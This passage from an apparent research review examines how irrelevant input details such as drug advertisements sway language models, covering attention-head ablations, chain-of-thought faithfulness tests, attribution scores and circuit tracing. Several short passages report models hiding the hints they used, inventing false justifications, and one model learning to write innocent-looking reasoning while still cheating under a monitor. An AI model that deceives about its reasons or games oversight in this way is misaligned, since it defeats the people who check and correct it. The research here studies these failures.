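Here the margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the stray word, and λ sets the penalty for each additional head. The first term rewards switching off heads that help the stray word, and the second keeps the set of heads small. The researchers then set the output of the chosen heads to zero (a form of ablation) and test the model on facts that the search didn't use.

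For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues found 36 such heads, or 3.5% of the total. In one example, they told the model that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" became the second and fourth most likely answers. After the ablation, those two words fell to 53rd and 68th, and the correct answer's margin over "Berlin" rose from 0.86 to 7.54. "Berlin" never appeared in the input, so these heads seem to affect words associated with the added text as well as the words in it.

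The pattern held across the whole set of test questions about capitals. The stray word's average rank was 1,757 for the question alone, 38 with the added statement, and 1,290 with the statement and the heads switched off. Switching off the heads thus largely restored the model's original output. The correct answer had an average rank of 1.00 in every condition, so there were few wrong answers to correct.

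The ablation also did more than undo the statement's effect. The average margin was 10.8 for the question alone, 7.7 with the statement, and 13.2 after the ablation. The search maximizes the margin rather than restoring its original value, so some of the chosen heads may support wrong answers in general. Across 15 kinds of fact, the search selected between 2.9% and 10.7% of heads.

Side effects were small on average but varied by subject. On ten sets of exam questions, switching off the 36 heads lowered the average score from 56.3% to 55.5%. The virology score fell from 51% to 46%, while the medical genetics score rose from 62% to 63%.

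The list of heads also varies between runs. Niu and colleagues repeated the capital-cities search five times and got sets of 60 to 96 heads. For any two runs, 32% to 55% of the heads chosen by either were chosen by both. That is far above the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but it means that several different sets can perform the task. Niu and colleagues suggest that other heads may act as backups, as earlier research found in other circuits.

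### Shared heads or separate ones

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of fact, so they concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the task. The conclusions of both 2026 follow-ups that searched for heads in a similar way contradict this, at least in part.

Zheng and Shi tested 19 types of relation, from countries and their capitals to objects and their materials. Their prompts put a true statement before a parallel question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept only the 1,722 of 2,280 cases in which the correct answer initially scored higher and the statement reduced its margin by at least 0.5 logits. The average reduction in these cases was 3.86 logits.

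They then switched off 80 heads found using one type of relation and tested the model on that type and others. This raised the margin by 4.7 logits on the same type and by 2.8 on types from an unrelated family. The second increase shouldn't have occurred if each type had its own separate heads. A search on a mixture of all the types found 80 heads that worked about as well on average as the sets tailored to each type.

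On average, the mixed set shared 33 of its 80 heads with each of the 19 single-type sets, compared with about 6 expected by chance, which suggests a common core. Zheng and Shi also point out that 75 of the 80 heads turned up in at least one single-type search, but this is weaker evidence because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of them. The results were similar for two other open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

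In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) also found heads shared across relations. They ran a separate search for each of 16 relations and picked the heads that at least half of the searches had switched off. These made up 2% to 4% of all heads, and switching them off roughly halved the entrainment. Switching off the set found for each relation removed nearly all of it, so specialized heads matter too.

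The original evidence for separate heads was weak. If five searches on the same relation return partly different sets, then finding different sets for different relations doesn't show that the model uses different heads for them. Niu and colleagues also found that turning off the heads for capital cities reduced entrainment for other relations. This worked as well for largest cities as turning off that relation's own set, but it had only about a quarter of the effect for company headquarters. The most plausible reading of all three papers is that relations share a core set of heads and also use some specialized ones.

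### What changes in larger models

Niu and colleagues saw no difference between their smaller and larger models, which ranged from GPT-2 XL to a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Size did matter in two later papers, but the direction of the effect depended on what the added text said and how the researchers measured its influence.

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared seven models from the Cerebras-GPT family, which differ mainly in size. The table shows how much each kind of text raised the stray word's logit in the smallest and largest models.

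| Text before the question | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One random word | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated true statement | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Related true statement | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| False statement about the subject of the question | 9.7 | 2.3 |

The larger Cerebras-GPT models resisted false claims much better than the smaller ones but were more prone to repeat meaningless words. A second family, Pythia, showed the same two trends. These trends may not hold for today's leading models, which are much larger. The effect of a random word had almost stopped growing by the last doubling in size in Cerebras-GPT, though it was still rising in Pythia.

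In the largest of these models, a false statement influenced the answer less than a related true one, the opposite of what Niu and colleagues found. The two papers used different kinds of false statement. In the newer paper, the text might state that the capital of Germany is Munich and then ask for the capital. A larger model is more likely to have learned the answer and can discount the claim. In the older paper, the false claim was about a different country, so having learned the answer gave the model no direct reason to reject the claim.

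Liu and Chu measured whole sentences instead of single words, in 26 models from seven families. They put a sentence c in front of a question q and asked how much likelier the model became to produce the same sentence as its answer. Averaged over the n tokens of the sentence, the measure is

E = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ [ log P(cᵢ | c, q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁) − log P(cᵢ | q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁) ]

For opinion statements, such as a reason for wanting neighbors who speak the same language, E fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest (32 billion parameters). With natural logarithms, this means each token became about 50 times more likely in the small model and 28 times more likely in the large one. The effect also shrank with size for true factual statements but grew slightly for false ones. That growth conflicts with the fourfold drop in Cerebras-GPT.

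Part of this measure reflects ordinary copying of sequences, since a model given the first few words of a sentence it has just read can easily continue with the rest. A single stray word has its effect without such a cue, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

Liu and Chu also measured how the added sentence changed the probability of answers that were not in the input. They call this change distraction, although it can be for better or worse. Distraction was greater in larger models. For one type of answer, the gain per token was about 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models and about 0.8–1.0 in the largest. They suggest that larger models pick up more of a text's topic and style. If so, an advertisement could strongly influence an answer that repeats little of it.

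### Copying is only part of the distraction

A stray word can become more probable without changing the answer, so Liu and Chu also let six models answer freely and checked whether their answers were correct. Each model came in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which has been further trained to follow requests, as chatbots are. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Question alone | After a true statement about something else | After a false statement about the subject |
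|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57% | 8% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 81% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67% | 54% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 81% | 81% | 65% |

The true statements sharply lowered the base models' scores but lowered the tuned models' scores by at most 7 points. Experiments on base models would therefore overstate the problem in chatbots. The false statements still lowered scores considerably after tuning, but they were relevant, since they were about the subject of the question.

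Removing the copying restored only part of the lost accuracy. On the questions used to test the ablation, the six models averaged 77.5% accuracy without an added statement and 60.7% with a true one. Switching off the shared heads halved the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 64.5%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Switching off each relation's own heads removed nearly all of the entrainment, yet accuracy reached only 62.1%. The ablation itself may have caused some of the shortfall, since it also lowered accuracy when there was no added statement.

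In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of irrelevant text other than copying. In their example, putting "Computers are useful" in front of "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Copying can raise the logit of "Computers", which makes "Berlin" less probable but doesn't change its logit, so something else must also have weakened the model's support for the correct answer.

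The researchers searched five open models for attention heads that attended to the added text and contributed less to the correct answer than they did without it. The information these heads took from the added text mostly made words related to that text more likely and had almost no direct effect on the correct answer, "Berlin". Their contribution fell because the rest of the input, including the question, now added less to the answer. The models still had the information about Germany, but less of it reached the point where they chose the next word.

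A limit built into attention may explain some of this. The weights that a head gives to earlier tokens always add up to 1, so any weight on an irrelevant sentence is taken from other tokens. In the heads that Kukreja and colleagues studied, some of that weight came from the words of the question. Most of the rest came from a marker at the start of the text, where heads tend to put weight that isn't needed elsewhere.

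These "intrusion heads" appear to be different from the entrainment heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 was among the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues had found for capital cities. If the two searches had found the same heads, the overlap would have been large. But chance alone would give an overlap of less than one head, so finding none doesn't show that the two groups are systematically separate.

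Kukreja and colleagues then stopped about ten of the intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy that four models had lost to irrelevant text on four tasks. One of these tasks, PubMedQA, is the closest to medicine in this line of research and asks questions about the abstracts of biomedical papers. The researchers added unrelated abstracts as distractors, and the intervention recovered 63% of the lost accuracy.

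### Why useful context and harmful distraction share machinery

A model has to use the words in its input to be useful. If a patient's record lists warfarin and a doctor asks which blood thinner the patient takes, the model has to make "warfarin" a more likely answer because it appears in the record. An advertisement for a different drug is part of the same input, with no label marking it as irrelevant.

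In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's attention to relevant text affects its answers. For each question, they gave a small Llama model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The model answered 59% of the questions correctly. The researchers then found the 20 attention heads, out of 672, that attended most to the right document, and changed how strongly they attended to it. Accuracy rose to 92% when they increased this attention and fell to 32% when they removed almost all of it, close to the 28% the model scored when the right document was missing.

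The same heads also attend to the wrong documents. When the model answered correctly, the top head gave the right document 29% of its attention and the most distracting one 13%. When the model answered incorrectly, the figures were 11% and 20%. In this account, distraction happens when the heads that retrieve useful information draw on the wrong document. This fits with the limit on attention, since more weight on one document leaves less for the others.

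If the overlap were complete, no one could reduce distraction without making the model worse at using its input. Some interventions do have this problem. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the final-position output of all the attention heads in the middle third of each model with what it would have been without the added text. In most cases, this restored between 41% and 90% of the logit that the correct answer had lost. But when the added text contained the answer, the same intervention removed between 33% and 87% of the text's benefit.

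More selective interventions do better. Of the 20 strongest intrusion heads in each model, only 3 to 6 were also among the 20 heads that did most to retrieve useful information. When the added text was useful, stopping selected intrusion heads from reading it preserved most of its benefit. Zheng and Shi likewise found that ablating their 80 shared heads did not impair simple tasks, such as correcting a misspelled word from examples. On harder tasks with made-up rules, ablation reduced how often the correct answer was among the model's top ten choices from 67% to 61%.

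So the overlap is only partial, but a medical case would still be difficult. When Kukreja and colleagues put useful and irrelevant text in the same input, blocking the intrusion heads' access to both made the correct answer less likely in three of five models. Their method blocks whatever part of the input the user specifies, but it can't detect which part is irrelevant. If a record contains an allergy and an outdated note, someone still has to identify the note as the part to block.

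### Two drugs that are nearly tied

Entrainment could matter most when two drugs are nearly tied, because small leads are the easiest to reverse. Suppose a model is choosing between two drugs and the first is ahead by 0.4 logits, which gives it a 60% chance of being chosen. If mentioning the second drug earlier in the input shifts the difference by 0.6 logits in the second drug's favor, the second drug is now ahead by 0.2 and the first drug's chance falls to 45%. If the first drug had started 4 logits ahead, the same shift would have lowered its chance only from 98% to 97%.

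The table extends the example to other pushes. Each figure is the first drug's chance of being chosen.

| Push towards the second drug | First drug ahead by 0.4 | Ahead by 2 | Ahead by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 80% | 97% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 69% | 94% |
| 3.9 | 3% | 13% | 52% |

Pushes of 0.6 and 1.2 are realistic for small open models. Kukreja and colleagues found that a paragraph of irrelevant text reduced the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer by 0.7 to 1.3 logits on average, depending on the model. A short irrelevant statement reduced the lead by 0.1 to 0.5 logits in four models and increased it in the fifth. The push of 3.9 is about the average that Zheng and Shi measured when the added statement closely matched the question, but the cases were selected because the statement did harm.

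This may explain why advertisements changed models' choices among reasonable drugs but not clearly towards suboptimal ones. If the model always picks the option with the highest logit, a small increase in a nearly tied drug's logit can take it from never chosen to always chosen, as happened in four combinations of model and scenario. This explanation is inferred from experiments on other tasks, and nobody has traced the effect inside a model choosing a drug.

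Entrainment may not be the main cause, though. The models had to choose one of four named drugs, so all four names were probably already in the input, and the advertisement only repeated one. None of these papers tests how much a second mention adds. The advertisement's claims may have persuaded the models instead, and persuasion would also have the most effect on near-ties.

The models and tasks in these experiments also differ greatly from those that AI prescribing would involve. The searches for attention heads used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests were short factual questions. When a model writes out its reasoning, the small effect of an irrelevant detail has more chances to change the decision, but the model also has more chances to correct for it by working through the patient's history. Liu and Chu turned off written reasoning in the Qwen3 models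 they tested, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

In a direct test, researchers would give a model the same prescribing cases with and without an advertisement, measure the logits of the competing drugs, and then ablate the attention heads that seem responsible for any difference. Outside researchers could do this now with an open medical model. Only the developers have the access needed to do it with the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

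## Tests of whether explanations reveal the detail

When a model recommends a drug after reading an advertisement for it, a patient who asks why may want to know whether the advertisement changed the recommendation, how it did so, and whether it would change the next one. The most direct way to find out whether the recommendation changed is a counterfactual test, which gives the model the same case without the advertisement, but this test reveals little about how the advertisement changed it.

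Comparing a model's recommendations with and without a detail often gives only a probability that the detail decided a particular recommendation. If the average rates from the advertising experiment applied to a single patient's case, the model would recommend the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advertisement and 35.0% without it. At least 26% of the recommendations made with the advertisement would then have depended on it ((47.6 − 35.0) ÷ 47.6), but nobody could tell which ones. The advertisement clearly decided every recommendation only in the four combinations of model and scenario where the rate went from 0% to 100%.

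The test also works only for details that someone thinks to change. For a message with 30 details, removing each one separately takes 30 runs, removing every pair takes another 435, and trying every combination takes over a billion. An explanation seems to avoid this search by identifying which details affected the decision. It can be the model's own written account, a set of scores for the parts of the input, or a map of the computation inside the model.

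### Hints missing from the written reasoning

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its decision by adding a detail whose effect they can measure. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision, so it should mention the hint in these cases.

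Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

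Those models are long obsolete, but later ones that write out their reasoning at length also often fail to mention hints they used. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. Chua and Evans found a higher rate for DeepSeek-R1, 59%, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no training in reasoning at length. This training seems to help, but the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the rate also depends heavily on the hints.

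Models can also invent reasons for their answers, which is a different failure from leaving out a hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes another part of the Anthropic research, in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

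### A search for influences that models don't mention

The hint test covers only the hints that researchers plant. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan applications differed in one sentence about religion, built a program that looks for influences automatically. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the written reasoning doesn't cite it. The program works in four steps:

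1. It sorts the cases into ten groups and shows three from each to a language model, which suggests attributes that might affect the decision. This model never sees the decisions themselves.
2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of a case, one that emphasizes the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. Another model rejects attributes whose two versions differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
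3. The model under test decides both versions. The program drops an attribute if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.
4. A statistical test compares the number of changes in each direction. The standard of proof rises with the number of attributes, because a long list will produce some differences by chance.

The researchers ran the program on seven models and three tasks, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Every model had at least one unverbalized bias. In hiring, five of the seven favored women without citing gender. Both Gemma 3 models, open models from Google, approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. This effect resembles the tone effects in the medical experiments, and the program found it without anyone suggesting it first.

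Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the loan decision changed. The program did not report religion as an unverbalized bias for the other six models because their reasoning cited it too often. A sentence that other models often mention in their reasoning can therefore influence one model's decision without being mentioned.

The 12.4% only approximates the share of religion's effects that the model disclosed. With one answer per version, run-to-run variation alone probably changed some decisions, and in those cases it was accurate not to mention religion. Mentions are also an imperfect sign of honesty. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographics and then dismissed them as irrelevant to the loan. The program counts a dismissal as a citation, even though the dismissed factor could still have affected the decision.

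To see how much the program misses, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B artificial preferences and told it to keep some of them out of its reasoning. The program caught 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly set aside all 40 that the model stated openly. This is a good result for preferences the researchers had already listed. But the program can't test an attribute that the model in the first step doesn't suggest, so it lengthens the list of tested details but doesn't complete it.

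According to HealthDay, 29.9% of written answers acknowledged a drug advertisement. That figure isn't comparable with Claude's 12.4% in the loan test, which covers only decisions that changed. Many of the answers about drugs would presumably have been the same without the advertisement. Leaving out an advertisement that made no difference doesn't mislead a patient about the reason for the answer, although the patient might still want to know that the model's input included one.

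### Is written reasoning still useful evidence?

Barez and colleagues argue against treating written reasoning as an explanation without further checks. They say a faithful explanation must meet four conditions: each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, the explanation includes every critical cause, and the steps are sound. Explanations that omit the hints fail the third condition. In another kind of failure, a model may miscalculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in a later step without noting the correction, so the written steps can't be how it got the answer.

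Researchers suggest that the mismatch comes from how these models work. A transformer runs many computations at once, while written reasoning is a single sequence of steps. Asked for the square root of 144, a model may recall the answer, calculate it and match it to similar problems at the same time. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning, it still answered 12. A written account can describe one of these routes and leave out others that also affected the answer.

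This problem matters in practice because people rely on models' explanations. Of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on models' written reasoning, 21.7% relied on that reasoning as a true record of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. Those 35 papers are a small sample of researchers' claims and don't show what hospitals do.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested three small open models with three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, a label hidden in formatting code, and black squares that marked an answer. By the hint test's usual standard, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type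 of hint. The reasoning therefore affected those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint.

They also generated many explanations for each question to see whether any mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in about 90% of cases. They take this as a sign that single explanations leave things out for lack of space. But a low rate of disclosure could also produce that figure. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A patient who reads only one explanation would then usually not see the hint mentioned. More attempts made little difference for the hidden label and the black squares, which suggests that the models rarely disclose such cues at all.

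Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation worthless. But when an irrelevant detail affects a decision, an explanation that leaves it out misleads in much the same way as an unfaithful one. If an advertisement tipped a model's choice between two drugs, an explanation listing only the chosen drug's real merits would mislead a doctor checking for that influence.

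Another reply is that explanations help people predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judged one case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer on a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

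gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, so they seem to contain some information about how the model decides.

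But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

This research gives the best evidence on whether a factor would also affect the next case, but mainly for factors relevant to the case. The patients in each pair differed in up to two features, such as age or type of chest pain. A model's explanation could accurately describe how it used chest pain and still omit the influence of an advertisement.

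Written reasoning may also be more trustworthy on hard problems, because a model that can't solve a problem without intermediate steps has to write the steps it uses. Choosing between two reasonable drugs probably isn't that hard, so the written reasoning could have little to do with the choice. Models also need to write out their steps for fewer problems than before. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the models it had tested before.

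Reading a model's reasoning can make a reader worse at spotting problems, even if the reader treats it only as a source of clues. Exame reports on a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the checker missed more with the reasoning, and in other tests reading the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems. A plausible account may have made some violations look acceptable. A well-argued case for an advertised drug could mislead a doctor in the same way.

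### Scores for each part of the input

Feature attribution doesn't depend on the model's own account. It gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. A popular version, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. Imagine adding the details of a case one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A detail's Shapley value is its average change:

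φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(earlier details and i) − v(earlier details) ]

Here v is the model's output, such as its margin for one drug over another, when it is given only the details listed. Ten details can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, so the software estimates the average from a sample of those orders.

Other methods can give different scores for the same decision without any being wrong. Suppose an advertisement and an old note both mention a drug. Either one alone raises the drug's margin by 2 logits, and the two together also raise it by 2.

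| Method | Advertisement | Old note |
|---|---|---|
| Remove this detail and keep the other | 0 | 0 |
| Add this detail to an input without either | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 |

Removing the details one at a time suggests that neither mattered, although removing both would change the margin by 2. The methods measure different things, and a reader who sees only a bar chart of scores may not know what was measured. The scores also depend on what replaces a removed detail, such as blank space or a neutral paragraph about the same drug.

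Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that common explanation methods often disagree about which features matter most, and that the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) establishes a more basic limit. It covers methods with two properties: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of the two models' scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

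A case with one feature shows the problem. If there is only one score, it has to equal the whole difference:

score = f(x) − average of f

Suppose two models estimate a patient's risk from age alone, with ages spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the first model the risk is age ÷ 100, and in the second it is 1 − age ÷ 100. Both give a 50-year-old a risk of 0.5, which is also each model's average, so age gets a score of zero in both. The score can't distinguish the two models, even though a slightly older patient would have a higher risk in the first and a lower risk in the second.

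Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can also happen with many features when the model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are. Someone who uses the scores to infer whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the model relies on a spurious feature, may do no better than guessing. The theorems don't show that the scores always fail, and they don't cover very simple models or methods that lack the two properties. But they give reason to doubt that a high score for blood pressure and a low score for an advertisement show what the model would do without the advertisement. The researchers note that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, as the counterfactual test does, can answer such questions better.

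### Maps of the computation

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the process that produces a model's answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) train a substitute for part of a language model. The substitute's units, called features, mostly respond to one recognizable concept each. For a given input, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then remove the weak connections to leave a diagram of the steps from input to answer. They test the diagram by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

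A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), describes a medical case given to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model had to name one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The diagram included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word wasn't in the question. Suppressing those features changed the answer to a symptom that fits a different diagnosis.

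Circuit tracing can also expose false accounts that a reader could not detect from the written answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would give that result. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate size of the sum, but when asked about its method, it wrote that it had carried the one.

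These examples come from the successful cases. The Anthropic researchers say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a small research model, the substitute produced the same next token as the original about half the time. Even for short prompts, the diagrams captured only a fraction of the model's total computation, and a person needed several hours to understand one. A hospital record with thousands of words would be much harder to analyze this way.

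The 2025 method also took attention weights as given, so it didn't explain why an attention head focused on one word instead of another. The 2026 experiments on attention heads partly address this, but the accuracy they recovered by blocking heads is an average over many questions, so it doesn't measure how much those heads contributed to any one decision.

Another approach is to build models that are easier to trace. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 research by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers in which most weights are zero and found smaller, clearer circuits. Such models would have to be much larger than ordinary ones to perform as well, which is currently impractical. Nobody can yet trace a whole prescribing decision by a leading chatbot.

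### Explanation or validation in medicine

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argue that doctors shouldn't rely on explanations of individual decisions at all. One of their examples is a heat map that colors the areas of a chest X-ray that most affected a diagnosis of pneumonia. The brightest area may contain cloudy lung tissue as well as the edge of the heart and a blood vessel. The map shows where the important pixels are, but not which of these features affected the diagnosis. A doctor is likely to assume that it was the feature a doctor would have used.

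They recommend thorough validation instead, at the hospital that will use the model and at others. In medicine, good trials can already justify a treatment whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works, as London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*.

The best argument on the other side is a case in which ordinary validation would have approved a dangerous model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their risk. A model that learned this pattern would predict deaths accurately in the hospital's own records, but using it to decide whom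 to send home could kill people. The researchers found the pattern because they could read the rules of a simpler model.

Rudin (2019) concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, not opaque ones with explanations attached. This position is strong for a risk score with 20 inputs but hard to apply to a chatbot that reads free text, since no readable model can do that nearly as well. Amann and colleagues (2020) argue on ethical grounds that without explanations, patients can't give informed consent or challenge a decision properly. That argument only supports giving patients explanations that are true.

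An experiment with clinicians lends some support to the skeptics. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps showing evidence of the bias accompanied those predictions, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

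Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested a task closer to prescribing in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. An AI's suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation, which showed how important each feature of the case was, had no further effect.

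There is a stronger case for using validation than explanations to detect the influence of irrelevant details, provided that the test cases include those details. But validation can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Testing the pneumonia network in Indiana showed that it performed poorly there, but Zech and colleagues needed further experiments to show that it relied on recognizing the hospital. Reading a model's reasoning or tracing its circuits can suggest further tests but can't replace them.

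If typos change 2% of a model's recommendations, a patient still can't tell from that average whether they changed hers. Running her message again with the typos corrected would tell her more than either the average or an explanation.

### People misreport their reasons too

One defense of AI explanations is that physicians' explanations are no better. People do often misidentify what influenced them. In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

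People sometimes defend choices they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained their choice by describing features of the face they had rejected. This is similar to how the model gave opposite readings of the same debt-to-income ratio.

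The doctors in the dosing experiment were similarly unaware of how the explanations affected them. There was no correlation between how useful they said the explanations were and how much the explanations changed their prescriptions. Asking doctors whether an AI's explanation helped them is therefore a poor way to find out.

Barez and colleagues still think that models should meet a higher standard than people. Investigators can check a physician's account against records and other evidence, but people often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Training can also teach a model to hide its reasons. In an OpenAI experiment, researchers penalized a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat. Researchers may also inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unethical or impractical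 with a doctor's mind.

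## Trials of remedies

A remedy has to stop a model's decisions from changing with irrelevant details while still letting them change with symptoms and lab results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical models, treats these as separate abilities. A trial that measures only the first can make a remedy look successful even if the model has also stopped responding to symptoms and lab results.

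### Removing or rewriting the detail

The most direct remedy is to remove the irrelevant detail before the model reads the message. Ordinary software can fix most typos and stray capitals, but it might change one drug name into another. A spelling checker that turned a misspelled "hydroxyzine" into "hydralazine" would replace an antihistamine with a blood pressure drug.

Tone and stray sentences are harder to remove, because doing so requires understanding the message well enough to rewrite it. A language model could reword every message, but it could also drop clinical facts or add new ones, as sometimes happened in the AI-written versions in MedPerturb.

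Even a very accurate filter will sometimes delete a symptom. If it wrongly removes 1% of relevant details, a message with ten of them will lose at least one about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Many of those losses won't matter, but without a filter, colorful language changed the self-care advice in only about 13% of cases. The best models have even less to gain, because irrelevant reports hardly affected how they read chest X-rays. A filter might also delete an old report that mattered.

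A structured questionnaire replaces the free text, so nothing has to be rewritten. The patient ticks "rash", enters the date it started and answers yes or no to fever, and the model receives no exclamation marks or "maybe". This should suit a narrow task such as renewing a prescription, where a pharmacist can list nearly everything that matters, but it suits an open complaint less well. The 21-year-old who convulsed while putting in an earring woke with intense anxiety, and a form about fainting might have no box for that. A box for other comments would let the patient report the anxiety, but it would also bring back the tone of free text. Some of the tone also remains in the structured answers, since a frightened patient may give a pain score of 8 where a calmer one with the same pain gives 6.

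### Keeping advertisements out of the case

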